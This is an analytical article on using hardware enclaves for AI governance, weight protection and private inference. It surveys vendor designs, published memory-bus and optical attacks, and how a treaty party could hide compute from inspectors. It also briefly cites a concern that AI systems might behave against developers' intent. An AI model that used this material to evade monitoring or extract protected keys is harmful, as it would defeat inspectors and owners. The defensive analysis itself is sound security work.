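When inspectors use enclaves to check how someone runs AI, they too must guard against the hardware's owner. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers how such checks might work under an international treaty. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

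Suppose a country has agreed to run only approved models. Its data centres could run each model in a confidential virtual machine, together with safety filters and software that logs every job. An inspector would request an attestation, much as a customer does, to confirm that this software was running. The inspector would not need to read anyone's conversations.

Physical attacks are a bigger threat in a treaty setting than in a commercial cloud. A government that wants to train a model in secret may have years alone with the machines, good laboratories, and influence over the company that made the chips. Gloria Z calls stealing keys with an interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit" in this setting. That seems right, since someone who has studied the published attacks would need only about $1,000 of equipment.

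Even an unbroken enclave would leave a gap, because an attestation covers one virtual machine and not the whole server. The owner could start a second virtual machine beside it with no monitoring. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose owner hides 1% of the work:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

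A treaty proposed by MIRI sets its strict threshold at 10²⁴ operations, which the owner could reach in under four months with hardware that looked fully occupied. An inspector therefore needs to account for everything a chip does, including work outside the enclave. Counters on the chip could help, but researchers have used a processor's performance counters to extract secrets from enclaves. Gloria Z suggests also measuring the building's electricity use and network traffic, and thinks there is no settled design for solving the problem.

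### What the hardware would need

The failures of existing enclaves suggest five requirements for confidential AI hardware:

| Requirement | Failure that shows the need |
|---|---|
| Memory inside the processor's package, or else checks for integrity and freshness | WireTap and TEE.fail read the memory bus, and Battering RAM and DDRop altered what memory returned |
| Attestation that ties together all the chips handling the data | An operator could borrow a report from a GPU elsewhere |
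| Secret keys that never enter external memory | WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from enclaves that used ordinary memory |
| A response to tampering, such as erasing keys | An attacker can fit an interposer in minutes and leave no record |
| Inspection of the hardware from factory to data centre | Someone could plant an interposer or an altered module in transit |

Memory inside the chip's package has no slot or connector where an attacker could insert an interposer. To reach the wires, an attacker would have to open the package and keep the chip working. Putting memory inside the package would also hide the memory addresses, which encryption leaves visible on an ordinary bus. The disadvantage is limited capacity, since the largest of AMD's new chips with built-in memory has 32 GB, according to HotHardware's *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X*,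 while a server can use terabytes.

A chip that still needs external memory would have to encrypt it with counters and check tags, which would slow the chip somewhat. The slowdown could be smaller for AI, because a model's weights don't change during inference. If the processor encrypts the weights with a new key each time it loads the model, each line has only one valid version, and an attacker has no older one to put back. Tags without counters would be enough to protect the integrity of the weights. Only changing data, such as prompts and intermediate results, would need counters as well. This follows from how freshness works, but none of these companies has announced such a design.

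To tie chips together, a host A and a GPU B could exchange public keys when they connect and use them to encrypt the link. Each would then sign a report that names the other:

A signs (customer's random number, A's software, B's public key)

B signs (customer's random number, B's software, A's public key).

A report taken from another GPU would name the wrong host, so the customer would reject it. This check works only while both signing keys are secret.

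The signing keys therefore have to stay in circuits that software can't read. The permanent code that starts the chip must also refuse old firmware with known flaws, because the theft of the root seed from AMD's Milan processors showed that protecting the keys in this way isn't enough by itself.

Designers of military equipment have more experience with tampering. Morin (2022), in *When is Cybersecurity Not Enough?*, writes that the makers of American weapons must assume someone will leave the equipment behind and an enemy will take it apart. Morin works for the chipmaker Microchip, which sells chips that detect unusual voltages, temperatures and clock speeds, and lets the customer choose how the chip responds. For confidential AI, notifying the owner would be useless if the owner is the attacker, so the chip would have to make its keys unusable automatically.

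### NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs meet some of these requirements and are already on sale. The GPU's memory is inside its package, so there is no place to insert the interposers that researchers used on servers. NVIDIA says the key that signs the GPU's attestations is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

It is less clear whether the GPU also encrypts its memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the B100 does, but the older Hopper-generation H100 does not. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on both Hopper and Blackwell, but the phrase may refer to the host's memory, since the same sentence covers the host processor. A buyer worried about someone opening the package should ask NVIDIA whether the exact model encrypts its memory.

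NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt the direct links among up to eight GPUs. A model spread over more than eight GPUs needs some other protection for the remaining links.

The protection reduces speed only slightly. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell GPUs, with up to 256 requests at once. Confidential mode reduced output by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Encryption adds a fixed delay to each batch of work sent to the GPU, so the slowdown is proportionally largest for small batches. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, also reports a small slowdown. On an H100 running a 32-billion-parameter model with long prompts, the enclave added less than 1% to the response time.

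Both tests measured speed, not security. The main weakness is still the host processor, with its ordinary memory modules. NVIDIA writes that the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure owner will steal the weights, and that its design means providers don't have to trust the host's software. NVIDIA also lists what the design doesn't protect: flawed applications, loss of service, software-only enclaves, and network and storage security. The list omits physical attacks, even though the infrastructure owner is best placed to carry them out.

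### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job. According to Gloria Z, the user's device checks the server's attestation before connecting. This check is useful only if the company also keeps public records of its software and lets outsiders examine it.

Apple controls more of the hardware than NVIDIA does, because it designs its own processors and servers. HotHardware notes that Apple's M-series chips have memory on the processor package. If Apple's cloud servers are built the same way, they have no memory slots where an attacker could insert an interposer, though the package may be easier to open than a GPU's.

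Apple also claims to inspect its supply chain. In its 2024 description of the system, it said it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch, and that an outside observer monitors the process. These measures are unusually close to the defenses needed against the attacks on ordinary servers. But the description is Apple's own, and images taken at the factory can't reveal a change already hidden inside a chip.

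Google has its own accelerators, called TPUs. Gloria Z reports that both companies mention enclave support for accelerators in their designs. An accelerator's enclave protects a prompt only once the prompt reaches the accelerator, so Google's resistance to interposers also depends on the host processors and their memory.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that users of these clouds still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, the operators of outside networks, and the systems that monitor for abuse. Apple is both manufacturer and operator, so its attestation amounts to Apple vouching for itself. That may satisfy someone who already owns an iPhone, but it wouldn't satisfy an inspector who suspected the company. These clouds also don't help a laboratory that needs to install its model in a customer's building.

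### AMD's chips with tamper sensors

AMD's Versal TR chips address attacks on the chip itself. Manufacturers usually mount fast chips face down, which leaves the bare back of the silicon facing up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker can remove the lid, grind the back thinner and watch transistors switch, or fire a laser at them to cause errors. Shields in the wiring on the other side of the chip don't detect these attacks.

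In Versal TR, AMD bonds a second chip, which contains a grid of sensors, over the whole back of the main chip. TechRadar reports that the second chip monitors for physical attacks and stops the main chip from starting if someone tampers with the second chip or removes it. AMD also describes a "cryptographic binding" between the two but hasn't explained it. It is probably meant to stop an attacker from fitting a substitute. Versal TR also has improved detectors for sudden changes in voltage, which researchers have used to extract keys from AMD's server processors.

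AMD says that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof, and that the protection covers only specified attack methods. Outsiders can't test the protection before samples arrive in the second half of 2027.

Versal TR is for customers in defence, finance, networking and industry, and doesn't change what AMD promises for its server processors. A sensor on the back of a chip wouldn't detect a board fitted between a memory module and its slot. AMD plans chips with memory inside the package, but in a different Versal family, with samples due at the end of 2026. HotHardware lists the main advantages as speed and up to 60% less board area, so the security benefit may be incidental. A confidential AI processor would need to combine the sensor with in-package memory.

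### What RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI expect of enclaves

RAND, an American research organisation, has published advice that points in two directions. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that leading state hackers might try to steal them. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the report, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for these levels when it is available, on three conditions:

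- The enclave has protection against physical attacks.
- The enclave itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- Auditors have checked and signed the code in advance, and confirmed that it doesn't leak the weights.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their server enclaves' security guarantees, so these products don't meet the first condition by themselves. Yet RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a practical guide, lists SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV among its off-the-shelf solutions. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The page has no warning about attacks on the memory bus. Anyone protecting valuable weights should follow the conditions in the 2024 report, not Vaultody's claim.

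The second condition also rules out a key broker that runs outside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the cloud provider runs the broker, the provider can use it to decrypt the weights. An intruder who takes over the developer's account could do the same by editing the access policy. Running the broker inside the enclave avoids this, but an internal broker is harder to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage. It also puts the key in whatever memory the enclave uses.

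Anthropic presents enclaves as only a partial defence. Its guide with Pattern Labs lists physical access, hardware altered before delivery and stolen attestation keys among the risks that a system inherits from its components. It recommends prompt updates, several layers of defence and outside security reviews. For the most dangerous models, it suggests hiding the weights even from the developer's own staff, from training onward.

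In a document on its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI similarly describes hardware-backed security as one of several layers of protection. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, enclaves and attestation give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali lists trust boundaries, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

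### Private inference in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside isolated, attested hardware, where OpenAI's engineers are not supposed to be able to read them. The company is adding capacity but has set no date for general release. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has not disclosed the system's technical details. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell which attacks it would resist.

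OpenAI still wants to detect misuse by customers whose prompts it can't read, so in September it began introducing a companion system, Private Safety Processing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of activity. The customer can then investigate and appeal. Such monitoring makes a private service more acceptable to a laboratory, but customers must also trust another program with their prompts.

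Anthropic announced its research on confidential inference as a way to protect both its model weights and its users' data. Its closest product for businesses, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, uses a different approach. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, describes it as a misuse-monitoring system in beta testing that lets companies keep their own data.

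The Canadian developer Cohere has gone further by selling a product. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that since September customers have been able to run Cohere's models in TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, at no extra charge. A Cohere director told Kerner that nobody, including the cloud provider, can see customers' data. That claim is too strong if the provider is willing to open the server, because the product depends on the same host processors that TEE.fail and DDRop defeated. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that an Intel service checks the attestations. Having a separate company do the checking helps protect customers if Cohere is dishonest, but not if an attacker has stolen an Intel key.

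Few professionals have examined the software around these enclaves. Miller knows of one professional audit of the software behind several smaller providers, a 2025 review of dstack, and of no bug bounty that covers their private inference. One of these providers, Venice, offered encrypted chats in which the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encryption, so Venice's server could replace that key with its own and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews of the code, one of them Miller's, missed this flaw, which better chips would not have fixed.

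The table separates what people can use now from what companies have only announced or requested:

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | What rests mainly on the maker's word |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | On sale | The secrecy of the signing key and the encryption between GPUs |
| Apple's and Google's private clouds | In service | The physical protection of the servers |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | On sale | That the cloud provider can't see the data |
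| OpenAI's Private Inference | Closed test | Nearly everything, since the design isn't public |
| Hazy Research's system and *OpenPcc* | Research prototypes on standard hardware | Little, because the designs are open, but Hazy Research warns that nobody has audited its code |
| AMD's Versal TR | Announced, with no samples yet | All of the new tamper protection |
| Chips that account for all their work | Proposal | Nothing to test yet |

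Independent evidence is strongest about speed and the weaknesses of the host processors, but there is almost none about tamper protection on AI hardware.

### Who wants custom hardware

In 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six measures, listing trusted computing for AI accelerators first. OpenAI's reason was that model weights are files, which someone could steal. According to The Decoder, the aim is for accelerators to prove their identity cryptographically and for weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, with only authorised GPUs able to decrypt them. The proposal resembles the single-enclave design and would take the host's memory out of the weights' path.

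OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, later went further in TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, calling for secure execution paths in processors and accelerators, measurements that could reveal abnormal behaviour, and switches to stop a cluster of machines in real time. Ho is partly concerned that the AI itself might behave in ways its developer didn't intend. A chip built for this purpose could share some features with one built for treaty inspectors, since both need measurements that the monitored software can't falsify.

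OpenAI designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. According to the Tribune's *We made a chip and it is fast* (2026), the company wanted faster responses and lower power use. In OpenAI's tests, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems. Those results don't show whether it can attest to its software or encrypt its memory. Jalapeño shows that an AI laboratory can commission its own silicon, but not that one has built confidential hardware.

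AMD expects to sell Versal TR to companies that now build their own protective enclosures, work that takes specialist engineers and extra testing. Gloria Z wants hardware that several distrustful parties could examine, so favours open chip designs over any one company's product.

### The case against building it

Cost has held back this kind of protection before. The French research institute CEA-Leti demonstrated a shield for the back of a chip in 2017. According to TechRadar, researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such defences work very well but are expensive and need a lot of customisation. A large laboratory could spread the expense over many thousands of accelerators, but a hospital that wants one confidential server would depend on a manufacturer deciding that enough customers would pay.

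Development time is a weaker objection to custom chips than it used to be. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño went from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own AI models. The Tribune says the nine months ran only to tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, but that is still fast. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of the year. However, a chip's security takes longer to establish than its speed, because independent researchers can't start attacking the chip until they have it, and correcting a flaw in its fixed circuits requires making a new chip.

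Outside researchers may never get to examine a chip that stays inside one company's data centres. The public knows a lot about the weaknesses of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP because anyone could buy a server and take it apart. If nobody publishes a physical attack on Apple's servers, that may mean the servers are strong, or only that few people outside Apple have examined one.

Custom hardware also requires a great deal of trust in its maker. Whoever controls the root key can certify a false chip and sign attestations for it without opening any server. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the problem to accept and suggests spreading trust over several keys held by different parties. Another idea is to derive a chip's identity from tiny random variations in its manufacture, so that no company has to create the key and install it.

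Open designs would make chips easier to review and trust. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which publish designs for security chips. These chips are small components, some of them already in commercial products, and nobody has published a comparable design for a leading AI accelerator. A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so an inspector would still have to check the manufacturing or trust someone who had.

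Optical probing limits the protection that custom hardware can provide. Putting memory in the package keeps out a $159 interposer, but doesn't stop someone who can thin the silicon and observe it with infrared light. In September 2026, AMD acknowledged that a researcher had used this method to recover part of the protected configuration of an older family of its programmable chips, and said such access was outside the threat model. Nearly every data-centre technician would lack the necessary equipment and skill, but a government hiding its work from treaty inspectors would not. It could take one chip to a laboratory and ruin several others while practising, because it would need only one working key.
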